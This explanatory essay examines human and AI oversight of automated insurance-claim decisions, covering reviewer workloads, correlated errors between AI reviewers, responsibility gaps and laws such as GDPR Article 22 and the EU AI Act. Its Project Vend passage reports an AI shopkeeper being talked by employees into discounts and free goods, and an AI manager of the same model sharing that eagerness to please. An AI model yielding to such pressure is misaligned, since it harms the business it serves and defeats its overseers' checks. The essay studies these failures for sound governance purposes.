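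Access to the original documents can help a reviewer catch a misleading summary. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact passages that support each statement, separating evidence from inference, and pointing out conflicting sources. They also warn that citing a document can make a conclusion seem credible even when the document doesn't support it, so someone has to follow the links. If a summary contains 12 linked statements and each takes a minute to check, the reviewer needs 12 minutes but has only 7.2. If one statement is false and she checks three at random, she has a one in four chance of finding it. She would do better to check the two statements that the refusal depends on, which are what the policy excludes and the evidence that the exclusion applies.

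However, links don't show what a summary leaves out. The summary of the burst-pipe claim would pass this check, because the plumber did mention damp and the policy does exclude it. To find the overnight split, the reviewer has to read the plumber's report. The insurer could require her to open the most important original document in every claim. That wouldn't help with the cracked-wall claim, because she already has the whole report and can't interpret it.

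### Tests and checkable proofs

Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A programmer can run tests on code she could not have written, and a simple program can recalculate what an insurer owes. If the damage is $9,400, the customer pays the first $500, and the policy pays at most $8,000, then the insurer owes $8,000, however the AI reached its answer.

Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into computer code or another formal language, and a program then works out the answer. The reviewer therefore sees the steps that actually produced the answer. Young notes that the method does not work for open-ended questions that cannot be translated in this way. The AI can also translate a question wrongly. If it enters the burst pipe as gradual damage, the program will correctly calculate a payment of zero from that wrong entry.

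Tests can still narrow down what needs an expert. The reviewer of the cracked wall can check that the engineer examined the right house and that the dates match the policy. The insurer could then send the one remaining question, about soil, to an independent engineer. If the engineer charges $300, corrects 90% of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right decisions, then under the escalation rule the referral is worthwhile on a $40,000 claim whenever the AI's chance of error is above about 3%. General reviewers would be a poor substitute, even at $12 a claim, if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

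### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can read every document in every claim without getting tired, and it may draw on more knowledge of soil than the reviewer has. Its main weakness is that it often makes the same mistakes as the first AI.

On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing the second AI with a more accurate one may therefore make its errors more like the first's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting. The errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical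 for human forecasters.

Newer models also make many of the same errors as one another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several AI systems grade work that people had already graded, including chemistry answers and language learners' essays. Two were cheap models that only choose among fixed answers and give a confidence level, and the others were ordinary language models. The language models repeated 96% of one cheap model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's, although independent errors would have coincided only about half the time. Passing the cheap models' uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single system. The human grades served as the right answers, so some of the shared "errors" may reflect a different but reasonable grading standard.

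This matters for the insurer's 95,000 unescalated claims, where the AI was confident and 1,000 decisions are wrong. Suppose a second AI repeats 85% of these errors and flags 1% of the 94,000 right decisions. It would flag 150 wrong decisions and 940 right ones. About 14% of the flagged claims would be wrong, which is above the 8.6% at which a human review is worth its cost. Reviewers with their usual skill would correct 90 errors and create 47, for a net gain of 43. At $2,000 per error, this is worth $86,000 a month, compared with about $13,000 for the reviews. The second AI would be a good investment, but both systems would have approved the remaining 850 errors. An insurer that took their agreement as proof that these decisions were right would become more confident in them without good reason.

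An AI that manages another AI can have the same blind spots. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which a version of Anthropic's Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, choosing products, setting prices and dealing with customers. In the first phase the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the AI into discounts and free goods. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI manager, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

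After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. The manager turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop revenue too. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, both AIs were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

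The shop did become more profitable, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager. It attributes the shared blind spots to the manager and the shopkeeper being the same underlying model. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Separating roles also helped, for example by having a different agent take over custom clothing. The experiment is weak evidence about any single change, because Anthropic also changed the model, the tools and the instructions, and many of the customers were employees trying to trick the AI. The models it used are also now old. Still, the manager reviewing the shopkeeper's requests had the same tendency to please people, and adding a level of approval did not remove it.

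A second AI should be more useful if it does a different job from the first. The insurer could give it the original documents without the first AI's summary or decision, and ask it to list every fact that supports paying the claim. In the burst-pipe case, it would only have to find the plumber's sentence about the overnight split. The insurer could also have an AI compare refusal rates between groups of customers, which might reveal the pattern in the storm claims. The insurer would have to test these systems on claims with known answers, just as it would test human reviewers.

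### What a signature can certify

A reviewer's approval usually implies that she has judged the decision and found it right, which she can't honestly say about the cracked wall. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when people appear to supervise an AI but lack the practical capacity to judge for themselves.

She could honestly sign a narrower statement. In it, she would certify that the claim went through every required step, including the check of the policy dates, and that the decision stayed within the limits for the AI and for her, such as the largest sum either may refuse without a specialist. She would list the documents she opened and the AI's statements she compared with them, and note that she did not assess the soil measurements. For the 95,000 claims nobody read, the head of claims could certify only the procedure, the limits and the error rate that random audits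 suggest.

Such a statement is more useful to the insurer than the word "approved". If 40 statements a month list soil measurements as unassessed, the head of claims can see that the company needs an engineer. A customer who appeals can also point to the question that nobody competent has answered.

The narrower statement can become a formality too, so the insurer would still need to plant errors to find out whether the reviewer's checks work. The insurer might also describe claims as impossible to inspect when it doesn't want to pay for the time. The reviewer should still have to judge problems that an ordinary reviewer can easily assess, such as a missing receipt or a misread plumber's report.

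Confirming that a decision stayed within the limits is only as useful as the limits themselves. If the insurer lets its AI refuse $40,000 claims based on measurements that no one on its staff can interpret, a reviewer can truthfully certify that a refusal followed the rules, but the homeowner may still have been owed the money.

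## Who answers for a wrong decision

A homeowner whose insurer wrongly refuses her claim may want someone to blame as well as her money. Some philosophers think that when a machine has learned its own rules, there may be nobody who deserves the blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the common view that blame requires control and knowledge. With ordinary machines, these conditions usually show who is to blame. Everyone knows what a candle does, so a man who burns down his house with one is to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because no user could have expected it.

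According to Matthias, developers and users both lose control over machines that learn. The programmer of conventional software writes every instruction and can find and fix any mistake. The developer of a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, doesn't write the rules and can't read them off the weights. If the machine keeps learning while in use, its behaviour also depends on surroundings the developer never saw. Because it learns by trial and error, it must make some errors. The developer can't predict or prevent any particular one, and the user knows even less.

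One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Matthias concludes that blaming anyone for such an error would be unjust. Since he also thinks that society can't do without these machines, he expects this responsibility gap to widen.

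Matthias rejects the idea of having a human expert check the machine's decisions and take responsibility for them. In a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, he writes that if every machine could have an expert beside it, nobody would need the machine. He adds that supervision is also impossible when the machine knows more than its supervisor or acts too fast. The example insurer has human reviewers for only 5% of its claims, and they can't judge some of those, such as the cracked wall that calls for an engineer.

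His argument is weaker for much of today's AI than for the elevator. Developers often release a fixed version of a model after training, which doesn't change with each case it decides. The insurer can test that version on old claims before using it. The test will show roughly how many customers the AI will wrong, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors, but it is very relevant to whether anyone should have used the AI.

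### The problem of many hands

It can be hard to say who is responsible for a decision even when no learning machine is involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or everybody together.

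Thompson (2017) shows in *Designing Responsibility* that few excuses hold up against these questions. One of the insurer's reviewers might say that if she hadn't approved a wrongful refusal, one of the other four would have. If that excuses her, it excuses all five, and nobody is responsible for the refusal. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked their options. Thompson would still hold them responsible, but only for choosing badly among the options they had.

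He admits that a few small faults by different people can add up to a disaster far larger than anything any of them did, and that even their combined shares of the responsibility may seem too small for the harm.

### Answering for a chosen risk

The best reply to Matthias is that the people who deploy a system are answerable for the risk they chose to take. A bus company that skips brake inspections doesn't know which bus will crash, but we would still blame it for the crash. Likewise, the executive who deployed the insurer's AI could have known that about 2,000 decisions a month would be wrong. Thompson similarly argues that executives are responsible for a subordinate's mistake if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they didn't foresee that specific one. Deliberate or negligent ignorance doesn't excuse them either, so an insurer that never audits its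 unescalated claims can't defend itself by saying it didn't know how many were wrong.

An executive can be answerable for a risk without being guilty of wrongdoing. If the insurer's former staff decided 3% of claims wrongly, the AI saves 1,000 customers a month from a wrong decision, and the executive has a good explanation for using it. Her explanation would be much worse if the staff had decided 1% wrongly and she had switched to AI to save on wages.

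This reply doesn't close the gap completely. Even careful people who take a reasonable risk will sometimes cause harm that nobody deserves blame for. Matthias says society handles such accidents by spreading the cost through insurance and taxes. We treat the honest mistakes of careful human experts in much the same way, so the remaining gap is not unique to AI. He also concedes that a manufacturer may be to blame for selling a learning elevator without properly warning of its dangers, which puts some of the responsibility on the choice to sell it.

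### Can the company itself be to blame?

Christian List and Philip Pettit give another reply in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that an organization can itself be morally responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and controls what it does. To see why its members' responsibility may not be enough, suppose the insurer's three directors agree to let the AI refuse claims only if it is accurate enough and appeals are quick enough:

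| | Is the AI accurate enough? | Are appeals quick enough? | Should the AI refuse claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the first two questions and follows the results, it adopts the system, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. Although the company adopted the system, when a customer suffers, B and C can each say they judged the plan unacceptable, and A can say he sincerely thought it was safe.

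In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss Pettit's claim that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is, and they consider such conclusions too quick. The directors in this example seem to share some of the blame, because they chose to vote question by question, and B and C could have asked for a final vote on the whole plan. List and Pettit would also hold individuals responsible for their own contributions, so the dispute is about whether those contributions always account for everything the company did.

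Whether an organization is a moral agent matters less in practice than it may seem. Thompson points out that a court can fine it either way. But people inside the organization bear the consequences and have to carry out any reforms. If the organization alone is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all blameless, whatever each of them did.

### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worries that nobody will deserve the blame for a machine's error, but in practice somebody may be blamed anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

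One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from an indirect reading, which was wrong, so they believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but others had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

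### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Elish opens her paper with a crash that was then very recent. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel so that she could take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and it could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It recognized that a collision was imminent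 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake at all if braking could no longer prevent the crash.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

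It also listed contributing faults by Uber's self-driving unit. The unit switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the others. A few months before the crash, the unit had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It filmed every operator but rarely watched the videos. Even so, in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, so it had reason to suspect there were more. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's videos, and the company had rewarded her for good performance.

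The NTSB does not assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organization that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). He said the operator's and the software's errors were "symptoms of a deeper problem" (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019).

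Only Vasquez was prosecuted. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*).

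Elish's concept fits this outcome well but not perfectly, because Vasquez deserved some blame. She could have prevented the death by doing the one thing her job required, and she knew that the company forbade phones. But the NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and Uber's managers could have planned for this. The managers controlled the second seat, the brakes and the cameras, and none of them faced criminal charges.

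### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Investigators of Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments, traced the fault to people higher up. The scheme used simple automation, not AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. If a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then received benefits while out of work, his average was A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appeared to have concealed income while unemployed. The government demanded money back unless he could show otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

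In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, then investigated. Its commissioner, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the method had no legal basis. She found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about the need for a new law. Morrison rejected the findings against him. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, had known the cabinet proposal was misleading and had stayed silent. She criticized later ministers as well.

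The consequences for individuals have been milder than the findings. Campbell resigned from the public service within weeks. In September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. The commission could punish only those still working for the government, by demoting or fining them. Holmes had also referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate six people referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million of taxpayers' money.

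Matthias's argument doesn't apply to Robodebt, because anyone could understand the averaging rule and the lawyers had understood it. Robodebt is a clear case of many hands, and the inquiry shows that a determined investigator with access to the documents can work out who was responsible for what. It may also have helped that no official approved each debt, so there was nobody like Vasquez to take the blame. With an AI, senior officials could more plausibly say that they had not foreseen a particular error, but that would not excuse ignoring legal advice about the whole method.

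### How responsible overseers feel

The design of a system can also change how responsible its overseers feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. After each alarm, participants had seven seconds to pick one of up to six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

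Participants with only one option felt clearly less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, among whom there was no significant difference. They also chose faster and crashed fewer drones in the first nine rounds, because the only action left to them was the right one. Cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve results. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer. According to the paper's summary, the same was true of the AI, but the paper's results show a significant difference between participants with one option and those with six.

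Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. In the last round, though, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people with several useless options felt more responsible for it than people with only one. They may have been thinking partly of drones they had crashed earlier through their own mistakes. But if the appearance of choice is enough to make people feel responsible, a company could give its reviewers an "override" button they have no time to use, and they would blame themselves for the company's errors.

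The experiment measured only how people judged their own part in a game, not whom customers, courts or employers would blame. A study by Tobia and colleagues, in which people made mock judgements of doctors, is closer to that question. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who had followed an AI's standard advice.

### One wrongful refusal at the insurer

Consider again the burst-pipe claim in which the AI's summary left out the plumber's statement that the pipe had split overnight. Suppose the AI had estimated a 20% chance that its refusal was wrong, so the claim went to a reviewer, who read only the summary and approved. Five people or companies contributed to the result:

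| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who approved the system | Whether the AI may refuse claims, and the budget for reviews and audits | That about 2% of its decisions would be wrong |
| Manager who set the threshold | Which claims reach a reviewer | How many errors reviewers correct, and how many right decisions they spoil |
| Manager who set the workload | The time per claim and the documents that reviewers must open | That reviewers have 7.2 minutes on average, and how many planted errors they miss |
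| Reviewer | Whether to open the plumber's report and whether to approve | Everything in the file, if she had time to read it |
| Vendor of the AI | How the AI decides claims and writes summaries | How often its summaries leave out important facts |

The reviewer was the last person who could have stopped the refusal. If her instructions told her to open the plumber's report and she had her full 7.2 minutes, she should answer for not opening it. She is less to blame if an earlier claim had taken half an hour, or if her manager praises only speed. She should not answer for the summary's omission, because the summary gave no sign that anything was missing.

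Suppose the workload manager had told reviewers to open the main document in every claim without giving them more time. At two minutes per claim, this would add 167 hours a month, more than the 120 hours one reviewer has. His staff could not do that work, so he should answer for the documents they skip. At the insurer's cost of about $100 an hour, the extra time would pay for itself if it prevented nine wrong decisions a month. If he showed this to the executive and she refused to pay, she should answer for the skipped documents instead.

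The threshold manager did his part, because the claim reached a person. If the AI had estimated a 3% chance of error, the refusal would have gone out unread, and he would have to explain to the customer why the insurer reviews only claims above 8.6%. His explanation would be reasonable, though it wouldn't help her. But 8.6% is the right threshold only if reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see. If they correct 30%, the threshold should be 16%, and reviewing claims between 8.6% and 16% does more harm than good. In that case, he should answer for never having checked how many errors reviewers correct.

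The vendor's share of the blame depends on what it told the insurer. If its tests had shown that summaries often leave out important facts and it didn't disclose this, it deserves much of the blame. If it disclosed the problem and the insurer let reviewers rely on summaries anyway, most of that blame moves to the insurer. The vendor can't be expected to know how much time the insurer gives its reviewers.

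The executive should answer for letting an AI refuse claims at a known error rate, for how much the company spends on finding the AI's errors, and for what happens after one is found. She need not answer for the omission of the plumber's sentence, which she never saw. But other summaries have probably left out similar facts, and only she can order a search of past refusals and pay the customers who were wrongly refused.

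These shares of blame do not have to add up to 100%. The reviewer's carelessness would not excuse the vendor's silence, since either of them could have prevented the refusal by acting properly. A company that treats blame as a fixed amount to divide encourages everyone to blame somebody else.

### Naming one accountable owner

Consultants commonly advise companies to name one person accountable for each AI system. Dan Leiva's version of this advice also gives that person the power to stop the process. Suppose the insurer's AI misreads a new clause and wrongly refuses ten burst-pipe claims a day. An owner with that power can switch it off the day an auditor notices. If three departments have to agree first and take three weeks, the AI wrongly refuses another 210 customers.

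Thompson offers a more careful version of the idea. Because it is hard to sort out responsibility after a disaster, he would appoint overseers in advance to watch for faults in how the organization works and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. He warns that adding the duty to an existing manager's job is not enough. The overseers need to be independent and to know the organization well, which is a difficult combination because people learn most about an organization by working in it and befriending colleagues.

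Uber's self-driving unit is an example of what he warns against. At the time of the crash, it had no separate safety manager, and the head of operations handled safety while also being responsible for keeping the test cars running. After the crash, the company created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing.

Shabad (2026) doubts in *The three-year test* that naming an owner for an automated system achieves much. In his view, only someone who made a decision, understood it and could have chosen differently can answer for it. A nominal owner can describe what the system did but can't defend it. He proposes asking whether a senior leader could explain an important decision three years later, under hostile questioning and without documents.

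This is a practitioner's opinion, and he offers no data for it. It is also too strict, because nobody authored the insurer's 95,000 unescalated decisions in his sense. But somebody chose the threshold, the review time and the size of the audit, and an owner who made those choices can defend them. Memory is not a good test either. His main example is Danske Bank, whose chief executive resigned in 2018 over a money-laundering scandal. Shabad reports that the Danish regulator complained that the bank had documented its decisions poorly, so its directors could not answer questions. Better records, written at the time, would have helped them.

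His warning does apply to an owner who has the title without the power. If the insurer made a junior manager the "accountable owner" of its AI but let others set the budget, the threshold and the vendor's contract, the manager would only replace the reviewer as the moral crumple zone. The manager could stop the system in theory, but might lose his job if he stopped it for a day and found nothing wrong.

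A real owner would see the audit results unedited, could change the threshold and the reviewers' hours, and could halt refusals without asking permission. The head of claims might qualify, but if her bonus depends on cutting costs, someone outside her department should check the audits. The others would remain answerable for what they controlled. If a superior refuses the owner's request, the insurer should record the request and the reason for the refusal in writing. If she had asked for the extra 167 hours a month and the executive had refused, then with that record, the executive could not blame her the next time a plumber's report went unread.

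## What the law demands of reviewers, companies and their leaders

A court can order an insurer to pay a homeowner's claim without deciding who is morally to blame for denying it. Separate laws address whether a person took a real part in the decision, whether the company owes money for it, and whether an executive neglected her duties.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for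 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. The leading judgment on the article's scope is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. It is usually known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

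The CJEU ruled that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, loan applicants like OQ would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe them one and the bank would not have one to give. They also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if no customer complains.

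The judgment only partly supports Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, which concludes that the involvement of bank employees made no difference because they followed the scores almost every time. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how banks use the scores and did not examine what bank employees did with each application. Their concern about a gap also arose because two companies were involved. It is unsettled whether a reviewer who nearly always agrees with their own company's AI would be treated the same way.

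The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to that question in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found too little evidence that their role was more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not explained their qualifications. A company that relies on its reviewers therefore needs more than a list of signatures to show what they did.

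### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on February 5, 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Under the UK's amended version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers may issue regulations specifying whether particular kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

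The UK now allows most decisions to be made solely by automated systems, as long as the company tells people about them and lets them respond, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A UK insurer could let its AI refuse a burst-pipe claim by itself, but if the claim included medical records of an injury, the insurer would need the customer's explicit consent or a recognized reason of substantial public interest.

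In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what it considers meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should assess the decision while her assessment can still change the result. She should be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and she should consider the data behind the decision. This applies to every decision she makes about a person, and the company should record how she was involved.

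The ICO adds that spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks involve no human. So the insurer's random audits do not make any of the 95,000 unescalated decisions a human decision.

Appeals fall under a different safeguard. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision, from human intervention, which a customer can demand afterwards. The person who intervenes needs access to the original facts and must consider any new evidence from the customer, so just rereading the AI's summary would not be enough. The company normally has one month to respond.

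The guidance is not final, but the ICO (2026) stopped taking comments on May 29. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the ICO must also write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which courts will have to take into account, unlike ordinary guidance. Until the code is written, the five criteria show how the regulator is likely to judge a company, but a court could read the law differently.

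Companies can easily misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. For a report on recruitment, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* comments that employers did not realize this.

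### California's rules on firing and on consumer decisions

California has several laws on automated decisions, each covering a different field. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on July 1, 2027. It prohibits employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that employers who rely primarily on such a system must also arrange a human review, notify the worker and provide access to data.

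That reviewer has to do more than agree. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), an article on the website of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that a person must "review and corroborate" the decision. According to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), the reviewer must supply her own evidence.

Suppose the insurer's AI recommended firing one of the five reviewers for clearing too few claims. A manager who looked at the same count and agreed would not have corroborated the recommendation. The manager might instead check whether the reviewer had received harder claims than her colleagues or had caught more of the planted errors. No court has yet decided how independent the evidence must be, or when a system is the primary basis for a decision. Employers may respond by describing the AI's recommendation as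 one factor among several.

California's privacy agency has issued regulations on automated decisions about consumers, and businesses already using such systems must comply by January 1, 2027. A person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the ICO's, but the regulations cover only lending and similar financial services, housing, education, employment and health care. The agency removed insurance from an earlier draft, so the regulations don't cover a refused burst-pipe claim. For health insurance, a state law has required since January 2025 that a doctor or another qualified professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary.

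### Effective oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for hiring and firing workers and for judging whether people can repay loans. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of what the Act calls "automation bias", disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

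These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

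Baum and Laux argue that the GDPR and the AI Act require different things. Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person took part in the decision, so a reviewer who approves everything could satisfy it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who is prepared and able to prevent harm, but that person need not handle every case. Baum and Laux therefore think a well-run monitoring system may protect people better than compulsory approval.

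The insurer's figures support them. To have a person review every claim at 7.2 minutes each, it would need 100 reviewers instead of five and would spend $1.2 million a month. If the reviewers corrected 60% of the AI's 2,000 errors, 800 would remain. But if they also wrongly changed 5% of the 98,000 correct decisions, they would add 4,900 errors, for a total of 5,700, nearly three times as many as the AI made. Reviewers would probably make fewer wrong changes on easy claims than on difficult ones, but they would have to wrongly change fewer than about 1.2% of the correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors.

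However, a focus on the whole system can neglect the individual customer. Even an insurer with excellent audits and falling errors can leave a particular homeowner with nobody to listen to her, whereas the right to human intervention gives her someone. The laws also differ less in practice than in their wording, because the Amsterdam court and the ICO both consider the quality of a person's involvement as well as whether anyone was involved. The AI Act itself requires individual checks in one area, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

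Article 14 would not apply to the insurer's home claims in any case, because the high-risk list covers insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health policies. For other uses, an August 2025 opinion from EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, calls for governance in proportion to the risk, including human oversight. It interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties.

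### Does 7.2 minutes count?

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to look at what the reviewer did with her 7.2 minutes. The ICO's criteria give different answers for two of the insurer's claims:

| The ICO's criterion | Burst pipe, where the reviewer reads only the AI's summary | Cracked wall, where she reads the whole engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in time to change the result | Yes | Yes |
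| Can influence the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Has authority to alter the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Has suitable training and qualifications | Probably | Doubtful, since she cannot interpret soil measurements |
| Takes the relevant data into account | No, because she never opened the plumber's report | Only in part |

Her formal powers are the same in both claims and would satisfy the first three criteria. The last two depend on her workload and training, which her managers control. If she doesn't meet those two, the refusal probably counts as solely automated even though she signed it, and the insurer owes the customer the same safeguards as if nobody had reviewed the claim.

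An insurance reviewer's approval rate would matter as evidence. In 2019, the ICO warned companies against reviewers who "routinely" apply the machine's recommendation, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). After SCHUFA, a lawyer could argue that the AI is making the decisions if a reviewer approves 95% of its proposals. But an approval rate means little without the error rate, so a fair court would want to know how many errors the reviewer had missed. An insurer that had planted test claims could answer.

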